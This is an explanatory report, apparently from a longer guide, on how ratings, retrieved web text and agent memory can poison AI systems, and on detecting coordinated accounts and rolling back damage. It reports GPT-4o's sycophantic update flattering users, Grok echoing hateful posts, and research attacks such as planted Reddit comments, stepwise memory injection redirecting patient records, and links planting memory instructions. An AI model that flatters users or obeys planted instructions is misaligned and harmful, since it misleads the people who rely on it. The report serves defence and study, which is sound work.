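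Their attacker alters the data once, before training, but a real attacker could watch how the chatbot changes and adjust the next batch of ratings. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived limits that hold even against someone who sees every step of training. The developer can tighten these limits by adding noise or by pulling the model toward a fixed starting point, though this somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy. So far the researchers have calculated such limits only for estimating an average and for simple classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two categories, not for language models. The researchers also assume that each new data point has the same small chance of being false. A group with many Sybil accounts could break that assumption by sending all its ratings in one week.

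### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a commercial chatbot trained on ratings involved no attacker. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

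OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ratings contributed. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

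A small increase in the weight given to users' approval can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a traveler wants to visit five cities in five days. An honest answer that the plan is too rushed scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If approval makes up 40 percent and users' ratings stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

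OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, unsurprisingly, because the trial relied partly on the kind of approval that had caused the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

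By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and a false claim that nobody discovers won't make anyone less satisfied.

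The episode shows that ratings can change a major chatbot's behavior for everyone, and that a large company's tests can fail to stop the change. It doesn't show that a small group could do the same. The ratings favored agreeable answers because many people like them, so a limit on each user's influence would have changed nothing. A group that wanted to alter the chatbot's general tone would have to outweigh all those people. A group with a narrower aim, such as spreading a false claim about one hotel, might need far fewer ratings and would be harder to catch. Millions of users noticed the flattery within days, but few people would ask about the hotel, and those who did might believe the answer.

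### Comparing the defenses

A cap on each user's influence is the simplest protection. Without one, a single account could have supplied all 100 poisoned examples in the diluted news test. If the developer uses at most five ratings per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The cap should be a fixed number, not a share of the data. A limit of 0.01 percent allows one rating in a set of 10,000 but 1,000 in a set of 10 million, which may be more than an attacker needs. If each round of training builds on the last, the cap also has to apply to the total across rounds, or an attacker will add five more ratings per account in each round.

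The evidence for caps is indirect. It comes from the experiments in which an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and from Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee, which is based on the number of altered records rather than the number of people. A developer could adapt that guarantee by putting all of one account's ratings in the same part of the data. In the example with 101 models, 19 dishonest accounts could then never change the word, however many ratings each submitted, but 20 might. Neither a cap nor this guarantee does much against somebody who can create accounts cheaply. Caps also discard honest feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the chatbot's faults best.

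One defense is to exclude questions that dictate the answer. A chatbot can't describe an invented animal unless somebody has described it first, so the attacker has to put the false claim in the question. A program can compare the question with the answer and ignore the rating if the answer's main claim came from the user. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the filter would work against attackers who know about it and spread the claim over several messages. The filter would also exclude ratings of translations, summaries and corrected essays, all of which repeat what the user wrote. And it would miss attacks that encourage something the model already produces occasionally, such as insecure code, because the attacker can wait for it to appear and press thumbs up.

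*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes a related defense in which another language model rewrites every training example to remove malicious content and triggers. One version gives the rewriting model examples of safe text to work from. The defense is better suited to harmful instructions than to plausible lies, because the rewriting model can't check whether a guesthouse has bedbugs. Also, if it changes an answer, the user's rating then applies to text the user never saw.

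Of these defenses, using trusted raters has the strongest evidence, at least for ordinary errors. BlenderBot's reward model was more accurate when trained on paid reviewers' ratings than on four times as many ratings from users. Shi and colleagues also found that removing the preference pairs that looked worst for safety improved their reward model. But reviewers can't check everything, and random checks become less useful as the data grow. If 100 ratings are false, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one of them when there are 10,000 ratings in total, but the chance falls to about 5 percent when there are a million. It makes more sense to send reviewers the suspicious cases, such as a cluster of upvoted answers about a guesthouse that people rarely mention.

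Reviewers also need a way to check whether a claim is true, but even a correct label doesn't prove that an example is safe. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) altered images too slightly for people to notice and paired them with correctly labeled answers. With 2 percent of the training data poisoned, models that answer questions about images gave the attacker's answer up to 98 percent of the time. The attacker needed the model's weights and had to contribute complete pairs, so an ordinary user couldn't do this by rating answers. But a developer that accepts outside preference data would still be vulnerable after checking every label.

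Developers can test for planted claims when they compare the old and new versions before a release. Hillel's experiments support asking about specific subjects, since questions about the planted one revealed a change that the general test missed. They also suggest using multiple-choice questions along with open ones. The model already chose the false claim about the animal in more than half of the two-option questions when it hardly ever stated the claim in open answers, so a developer could catch it before users did.

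The hard part is knowing what to ask. The travel site can ask about every hotel it lists. Asking about 1,000 hotels 20 times each would produce 20,000 short answers per release, and a rise in the rate of false answers from 5 to 51 percent would mean about ten false answers in 20 instead of one. A general chatbot has no such list, but its developer can build one from the feedback by collecting claims that users upvoted and that the old version didn't make when asked plainly. These questions still won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

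## Limiting what users' text can do to a model's sources and memory

Even if a developer keeps a chatbot's weights fixed, strangers can influence its answers by writing text that it reads. Suppose the travel site's chatbot never trains on conversations but searches the web before it answers. The hotel's competitor falsely claims on a travel forum that the hotel has bedbugs, and the chatbot finds the post and repeats the claim to travelers. Fetching text when somebody asks a question is called retrieval. A system with memory also saves text from one session and reads it again in later ones. If the forum deletes the post, the chatbot can no longer retrieve it there, but a chatbot that has already saved the claim may go on repeating it.

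Private memory holds notes for one user and affects only that user's answers. Shared memory collects records from all users so the system can reuse a solution it found for someone else, but one false record can then affect everyone's answers.

### Jokes and advertisements in AI search

In 2024, soon after Google added AI-written summaries called AI Overviews to its search results, one of them recommended thickening pizza sauce with "1/8 cup of Elmer's glue." The advice apparently came from a decade-old joke on Reddit, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue*. The joke predated AI Overviews, so nobody had written it to mislead them.

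In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google attributed the glue answer to unhelpful advice from a discussion forum. It attributed another odd answer, about how many rocks to eat, to a lack of serious pages on the subject. Practically nobody had asked that question before, and one of the few sites that addressed it had republished a satirical article. AI answers are therefore vulnerable on unusual questions, as search rankings were vulnerable to link campaigns on rare phrases.

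Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire, reducing the use of user-generated content in answers that could mislead people, and no longer showing summaries for some kinds of questions. These limits also exclude good advice, since Google acknowledged that forums are often a great source of first-hand information. The company also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries produced a summary that broke its content policies, a figure that covers harmful or obscene material but not every wrong answer.

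Fortune (2024) later reported that Google sometimes still gave the glue answer to people who asked how much glue to put on pizza, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Removing the joke from Google's sources would not have prevented this. Counting the joke and the article as two separate sources would also have been wrong, because the article was only repeating the joke.

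Companies now plant such material, as vendors did on r/Biohackers. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the subreddit's moderators call this "AEO," or answer engine optimization, which means writing posts so that AI tools will repeat them. Reddit is an obvious target because it is among the sources chatbots cite most, according to a 2026 Bloomberg story carried by the Deccan Chronicle. Moderators can see the posts but not how often chatbots use them.

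Reddit's own figures also leave that question open. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported that Reddit had cut users' exposure to spam by 20 percent, but a post that few people see may still come up in an AI tool's search.

### How far one comment can spread

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how a planted comment could affect deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. These searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many of them gives less protection against a single false page than it might seem to.

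The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a cable subscription or choosing antivirus software. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. They then ran the questions again. Whenever that page appeared, they added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short excerpt from the search engine. They altered the search results on their way to the agent, so no false text reached the real web. These were the results:

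| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented product, out of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, out of runs that retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 38 to 51 percent of reports, but this counts only the runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. The rate across all runs was 22 to 37 percent with one altered page and 33 to 46 percent with three.

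The attack's success also depended on the subject. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent. The attack had no effect on reports about weight-loss supplements, because the agents rarely returned to the same user-written page. In a separate test with a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound 10 percent of the time.

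The main test favored the attacker in two ways. The researchers knew which page each agent had retrieved most often, and they assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its excerpt. They dropped that assumption in another test, in which the agents read whole Reddit threads. The researchers altered three pages per topic by adding a false recommendation of about 130 words at the end. Although the false text made up no more than 4 percent of what the agents read, 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the invented product.

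The tests didn't account for moderators, who might delete a real comment before an agent found it. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial products without posting false text on real sites, so for those products they only counted citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (three of 748) in those from OpenAI Deep Research. Commercial agents may therefore differ greatly in their exposure.

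The researchers also tried several defenses. The most effective was blocking eight large platforms with user-written content, which stops any attack through those sites. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A language model gave the scores, which may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. Blocking these platforms also doesn't stop attacks through smaller forums.

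Statistical filters for unnatural text did badly because the planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary comments. A filter that removed awkward writing would have removed honest comments first. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a manipulated report was very similar to the clean report on the same question. A developer could have a language model check every excerpt, which would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 percent. Zhang and colleagues calculated this increase but didn't test how many planted comments such a check would catch.

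### Grok and Tay

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update outside the language model, active for 16 hours, included old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts," including extremist ones.

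In a later part of the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI explained how this happened. Grok received the thread it was replying to along with instructions from xAI. xAI had told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, to reply like a human and be engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. When earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok therefore tended to match them instead of refusing or answering responsibly. xAI reported that it had identified these instructions through experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes.

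This is xAI's own account, and it may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. Users supplied the hateful posts, but xAI's instructions gave those posts much of their influence. xAI's explanation does not require coordination among users.

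People often compare Grok's failure with Tay's, but the two bots differed in several ways:

| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stored | Unknown; the repeat command didn't require it to store anything | By xAI's account, the cause lay outside the model; users' posts were in the threads on X |
| Who supplied the text | Users dictated some of it, and some probably dated from before the launch | Users wrote the earlier posts, Grok wrote its own replies, and xAI wrote the instructions |
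| How fast it acted | Within seconds of a command | In Grok's next reply in the thread |
| How the company undid it | Took Tay offline, deleted tweets and never relaunched it | Froze Grok's X account, worked to delete the posts and removed the old code |

xAI could fix Grok without retraining it if the company is right that the cause was in the instructions and not the weights. Users could still chat with Grok privately while its public account was frozen, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI also announced it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. Such a check would have helped Tay too. Developers should also test each change to a bot's instructions on threads that are already hostile, because tests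 on friendly threads won't reveal the harm in an instruction to match the user's tone.

### Poisoning a shared memory through ordinary use

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that a user could poison a shared memory without direct access to it. They tested agents that looked up medical records, shopped online or answered exam questions. Each agent saved past questions with its reasoning, and used the most similar ones as examples when answering a new question.

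In the medical case, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false note that A's records are now under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the question and its own reasoning to memory. The attacker then asks again several times, leaving out more of the note each time, and the agent imitates the reasoning it saved. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. A doctor who later asks about A may get B's records.

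On average, 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions produced the false reasoning, and 76.8 percent of later questions about the target went wrong. The shopping agent saved only tasks the user judged successful, but this didn't protect it because the attacker was that user.

Ordinary records sometimes made the attack less effective. As the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on one medical dataset, but it stayed above 80 percent on the other and in the shopping test. None of these questions concerned the attacker's target.

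Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that honest records about the target helped much more. When the agent's memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 62 to under 7 percent. It rose to 38 percent when the agent read ten past records for each question instead of three. The experiment used one pair of patients and only two to four poisoned questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 for each target in their medical tests. The result still suggests that a new patient, or a hotel nobody has asked about, is easier to attack than one with many honest records.

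### Links that write to private memory

An attacker can also put the same text into many private memories by getting each user to save it. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with buttons labeled "Summarize with AI." The button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The user sees the summary and may not notice that the assistant has also saved something to memory.

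Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than hackers, in fields that included health and finance. Microsoft counted only attempts, so its findings don't show that the technique works widely. It didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text, or whether the assistants' recommendations changed. It noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviors no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

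Microsoft also pointed out that many of these sites have comment sections. If the company's trick has led an assistant to trust the whole site, the assistant may also trust comments that strangers post there.

An assistant can save planted text to memory even if its user clicks on nothing unusual. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, put false instructions and facts into documents, web pages and emails that two agents read during ordinary tasks. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34 percent of cases and Hermes in 67 percent. In a later session, the saved text influenced OpenClaw 17 percent of the time and Hermes 65 percent. Combining the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent against OpenClaw and 43 percent against Hermes.

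Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents use memory. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Both agents ran on the same model, so the model can't explain the difference, but their other features might. A cautious agent presumably also forgets more of what its user wanted it to remember, but the study didn't measure that.

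### Which safeguards have been tested

Keeping users' memories separate should prevent one user's false records from reaching another. Dong and colleagues discuss this defense but don't test it, and they note that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account. Separation doesn't stop planted web pages or Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links, because those act through the user's own assistant. Separation also prevents users from benefiting from each other's experience. As a compromise, the travel site could save every record privately and copy it to shared memory only after staff have checked it.

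Recording where each item came from would let an operator delete everything from one account or web page, and let the chatbot give less weight to a forum comment than to the traveler's own words. Dash and colleagues recommend such records but haven't tested them. An agent can easily lose the records when it condenses a long session into a short note. In Dash and colleagues' tests, repeating a false claim across the material made it seem important enough to keep, and it got into memory 45 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 85 percent in Hermes. The agent should therefore keep the source of each claim in its summary and count repeated text from one source only once.

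Removing duplicates also takes little effort. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times. Deduplication would prevent that attack, but it wouldn't stop attacks that need only one entry.

Developers also try to make models treat fetched text as information, never as instructions. Dash and colleagues labeled some of the planted text as untrusted and told the agents to treat it that way. They didn't report those cases separately, but the high overall attack success rates suggest that labels alone are not enough. They also tested four filters for hidden instructions. The best caught 68 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text. It caught 84 percent of the more obvious attacks, such as explicit commands to remember something, but only about 42 percent of those that looked like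 ordinary facts or past experience. Even perfectly separating information from instructions would not have stopped the glue answer or an invented restaurant, because both reached the system as information.

Filters on users' questions have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues asked a language model to flag questions that redirected one patient's data to another. It caught 261 of 270 attacks on the medical agents but none on the other two agents. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, the model caught some attacks on every agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary questions on one medical dataset.

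Sunil and colleagues had a model score each record for trustworthiness before deciding whether to save it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, so it had no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 records with perfect scores, 54 of which were poisoned. The researchers suggest checking redirected patient numbers independently, against a database that users can't change.

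Requiring several independent sources follows the same principle, but none of these studies tested it. If the travel site's chatbot needs three sources before it repeats a complaint about bedbugs, the competitor can post in three threads for free. Requiring one source that users can't edit, such as an inspection record, would be much harder to get around. It would also suppress a true complaint until an inspector visits, so in the meantime the chatbot could report that guests have complained about bedbugs but nobody has confirmed them.

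Users can inspect and delete what Copilot and many other assistants have saved. Microsoft recommends doing this regularly but presents no evidence that people do, and concedes many wouldn't know how. An assistant could instead show the exact text and its source before saving anything it read on a page. A vague question isn't enough, since in one of Dash and colleagues' attacks a hidden instruction took effect when the user gave an ordinary answer such as "yes." The agents saved the planted text in 68 and 76 percent of cases.

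Reviewers who read entries one at a time can also miss an attack. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes one that builds up from individually harmless tasks and saved experiences. Reviewers of a shared memory should therefore also test what the agent does after reading several related entries together.

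## Detecting a coordinated campaign and undoing its effects

A false rating, traffic report or saved note often looks harmless by itself. Operators are more likely to spot a campaign if they compare accounts, because accounts that one party controls tend to do the same things at the same times. An operator that finds such a group still has to decide what to do about the accounts and how to remove what the system learned from them.

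### Finding accounts that act together

A customer who pays for 1,000 likes usually wants them by a deadline, and the supplier has a limited number of machines. The accounts therefore tend to act on the same targets at about the same time, often from the same internet addresses. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to search for this pattern on Facebook and Instagram. It worked in four steps:

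1. Separate actions by type, such as page likes or photo uploads, because accounts that like pages together may do nothing else together.
2. Match actions. Two actions by different accounts match if they share a target or an internet address and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is over a period such as a week. This is the number of matches divided by the number of different actions: matches / (A's actions + B's actions − matches).
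4. Link every pair above a threshold, and collect the linked accounts into groups. Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200.

Suppose two accounts each review ten hotels in a week, and eight of the reviews match. Their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. Two real guests who complain about the same broken elevator on the same evening match only once. If each also reviewed nine other hotels, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. The method therefore doesn't flag people for a single shared complaint, but it could still flag campaign volunteers who post at agreed times every day.

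An account needs to resemble only one member of a group to join it, so a chain of resemblances can bring in honest users. Facebook limited the harm by canceling only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the group.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99 percent of the flagged accounts were malicious. Facebook's other systems already covered three of the types of activity, but they had missed more than three-quarters of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for those types. The checks don't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed, and attackers have had more than a decade to adapt.

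Attackers can try to avoid such a detector by spreading their actions over more time, targets or internet addresses. With a matching window of an hour, at most 168 accounts can like one page in a week without any two of them matching. Collecting 10,000 likes this way would take more than a year. But attackers don't have to avoid every match, as long as each pair of accounts stays below the threshold. Cao and colleagues proved that the number of accounts that could then act on one target undetected in a week is at most the number of ways to choose half of that week's matching windows. For 168 windows this is about 2 × 10⁴⁹, so the proof offers no practical protection. The real limit is probably much lower, but they couldn't calculate it. A better reason to expect accounts to act in synchrony is that the attackers' customers want results quickly.

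Small groups also escape detection, including the 50 accounts run by a hotel's competitor. SynchroTrap's weekly grouping alone could take about 15 hours, which is soon enough to correct a hotel's rating but too late for a trending list, where attackers may delete their posts within minutes.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose that 0.5 percent of a site's million accounts are coordinated. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

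| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

About two in three flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector correctly clears 99 percent of honest users. There are so many honest users that wrongly flagging 1 percent of them produces more mistakes than there are coordinated accounts to catch. For 99 percent of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 21,000. Facebook reached that precision partly by ignoring small groups.

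If the site bans every flagged account automatically, 9,950 honest people lose their accounts. Quietly ignoring the flagged accounts' ratings does much less damage and corrects the scores just as well. Suppose a hotel has 200 honest ratings averaging 4.0 and 100 false one-star ratings, for a mean of 3.0. Ignoring the flagged accounts removes about two of the honest ratings and 95 of the false ones, which raises the mean to about 3.9.

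This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly, but honest people who behave alike are more likely to get flagged together. If the detector flags all fifty guests who reported the broken elevator, their complaint disappears. Staff should review a case whenever ignoring the flagged accounts would noticeably change what users see.

A second test can justify stronger measures. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 98 percent of the accounts that both tests flag are coordinated. The second test shouldn't also measure timing, or it will probably flag the same innocent people.

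Correctly flagging an account doesn't always justify banning it. Facebook's staff classified accounts that had promoted malicious apps and found that 64 percent belonged to real people whom attackers had hacked or tricked, while 29 percent were fake. Facebook challenged suspicious accounts with tests such as CAPTCHAs, which let real owners continue. Some attackers also passed, and SynchroTrap caught between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts more than once.

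### What fake engagement survived in late 2025

Outsiders can measure a platform's defenses by buying fake engagement and watching how much of it disappears. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia, has published such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest test, in which researchers bought engagement on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They created 126 nonpolitical posts and paid for about 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views, which came from some 30,000 fake accounts.

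They put the cost at €252, about a quarter of a cent per item. But they also give €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the cost of the main purchases is uncertain.

The researchers checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five:

| Platform | Fake accounts still active | Fake engagement still visible |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 4% | 70% |
| X | 18% | 43% |
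| YouTube | 45% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 45% | 100% |
| Facebook | 61% | 79% |
| Instagram | 78% | 84% |
| TikTok | 96% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. But removing an account often left its effects in place. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but kept most of their engagement. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. An operator should therefore recalculate its engagement counts whenever it bans an account for manipulation.

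The table shows only what visitors could see. A platform might ignore a fake like when it ranks posts but still include it in the displayed total. This would protect the ranking but mislead people who trust the total.

User reports helped little. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok removed fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it, but not from their other posts. An operator that confirms fake engagement on one post should check what else the same accounts promoted.

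The price of a fake account didn't indicate how long it would last. An account cost less than one euro cent on Instagram and about 72 cents on VKontakte, which fits the two platforms' removal rates, but X removed 82 percent of accounts that cost little more than a cent. Price may reflect how hard an account is to create but not how soon the platform will find it.

More sophisticated accounts may survive longer than these. The report includes an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts post less, vary their AI-written text, and comment under journalists' and influencers' posts instead of mainly promoting each other. Thousands of honest comments may also arrive on a popular post within the same hour, so matching times there are weak evidence of coordination.

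### Testing what a contribution does to the model

An operator can also judge training data by its effect, using a method called "reject on negative impact", which drops data that makes a model do worse on a trusted test set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* after attacking SpamBayes, a program that learned which words were typical of spam. They sent it emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The program learned from these emails as spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1 percent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail.

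To test the defense, the researchers trained a filter on 20 messages, trained it again with one suspicious email added, and compared the two versions on 50 other messages. They did this five times with different samples. Averaged over the five runs, each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught all the attack emails and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

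Checking 10,000 contributions could take 100,000 rounds of training, at up to ten rounds per email. This is feasible for a tiny spam filter but not for a large language model. A developer could instead test one group of accounts at a time, such as those that a synchrony detector has linked. This takes fewer rounds and may reveal harm that is too small to measure in a single contribution.

The method failed against narrow attacks. In one, the emails contained words that the attacker expected in a particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The defense couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because their main effect was on a future message that the test set didn't contain. Similarly, false reviews of one guesthouse would pass if no test question mentioned it. The travel site can add questions about every hotel, but somebody must then keep the answers up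 to date. If the trusted answers still list a hotel's elevator as working, the method will reject reviews from guests who correctly report that it has broken.

### Tracing, quarantine and rollback

Suppose the travel site discovers on March 20 that a competitor's accounts have been posting false reviews since March 3. Since then, it has recalculated its hotel scores every night, released a new version of its chatbot and sent its reviews to a partner. Recovery takes five steps:

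1. Trace. List every score, chatbot version and partner delivery that used the false reviews. This requires a log of who supplied each input, when it arrived and which versions used it.
2. Quarantine. Move the suspicious reviews to a place where nothing can learn from them. Keep them, because staff will need them for appeals and for testing the repair.
3. Roll back. Restore the last chatbot version that used nothing from the campaign.
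4. Retrain on the remaining reviews, then ask about the affected hotels by name before release.
5. Tell users. Correct the hotels' pages, explain what happened, and contact travelers who may have booked or canceled because of the false reviews.

The log is essential because developers can't reliably work backward from a model's behavior to the data that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, by Li, Li and colleagues, found that even the most advanced ones failed to reliably trace a poisoned result to the data responsible.

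Counts are the easiest to repair, because the site can subtract the false ratings. But this doesn't recover the ratings that travelers would have left if the false score hadn't driven them away.

A campaign's effects on model weights are harder to undo. Restoring an old version can be quick, as it was after an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, but it discards what the model has since learned from honest users and requires a version saved before the attack. If the travel site keeps old versions for only two weeks, on March 20 it will have none from before the campaign.

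A developer without a clean version of the model can retrain from scratch or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data with less computation. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that a method should be called unlearning only if the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. They point out that many methods described as unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers, which can return when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little more.

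*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for removing the effects of poisoned examples from a trained model. Each method used a complete list of the poisoned examples and a tenth of the original computing budget. None matched retraining without those examples against every attack. One of the simplest methods, further training on clean data, raised an image classifier's accuracy from 81.7 to 87.7 percent after a broad attack, close to the 89.2 percent that retraining achieved. But it usually failed to remove narrow attacks, even when overall accuracy was high. The researchers suggest that poisoned examples change a model in ways that further training on clean examples hardly affects. They tested only small models, the largest with 355 million weights. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results varied considerably with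 the type of attack.

Even retraining can fail if the developer hasn't found all the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white patch to 1 percent of an image classifier's training pictures and gave them all the same false label, so that the classifier would mislabel any picture with the patch. Removing 80 percent of these pictures and retraining did not fix the problem, though in a set of 50,000 pictures that would leave only 100 bad ones. One unlearning method removed the effect with 10 percent of the bad pictures identified, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the researchers had instead swapped the labels of two categories.

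An operator should need less evidence to exclude input from training than to ban a user. Leaving out a few thousand honest reviews usually does a model little harm, while missing a hundred false ones may make the retraining useless. If the operator instead rolls the model back to a version from before the campaign, it only has to know when the campaign began and doesn't have to identify which reviews belonged to it.

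Copies of false information are the hardest to correct, as the false name for New York City on Mapbox's maps showed. The travel site can repair its own scores in minutes, but its partner may show the old scores until the next delivery, and other companies' chatbots may have saved the false reviews. The site could require partners to check a list of withdrawn reviews before each update. It has no such control over screenshots or strangers who have copied its pages.

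### A checklist from Microsoft's review questions

The questions that Marshall and colleagues wrote for Microsoft's security reviews in 2019 still work well as a checklist, provided that teams answer with evidence. "We monitor our data for anomalies" is a poor answer because nobody can check it. For the travel site, good answers would include the following:

| Question | What a good answer includes |
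|---|---|
| How would you know if someone had poisoned your data? | The alarms, who receives them, and how many planted fake accounts they caught in the latest test |
| Who can contribute to your training data? | Every source of input, the cost of one false contribution, and the limit per account |
| Could you trace a problem to where it entered the data? | A demonstration in which staff pick any review and list every version that used it |
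| Can you quarantine hostile data and retrain? | The date of the last drill, how long it took, and how much honest input it lost |
| Can you return to an earlier version? | Which versions the site keeps, for how long, and who can order a rollback at night |
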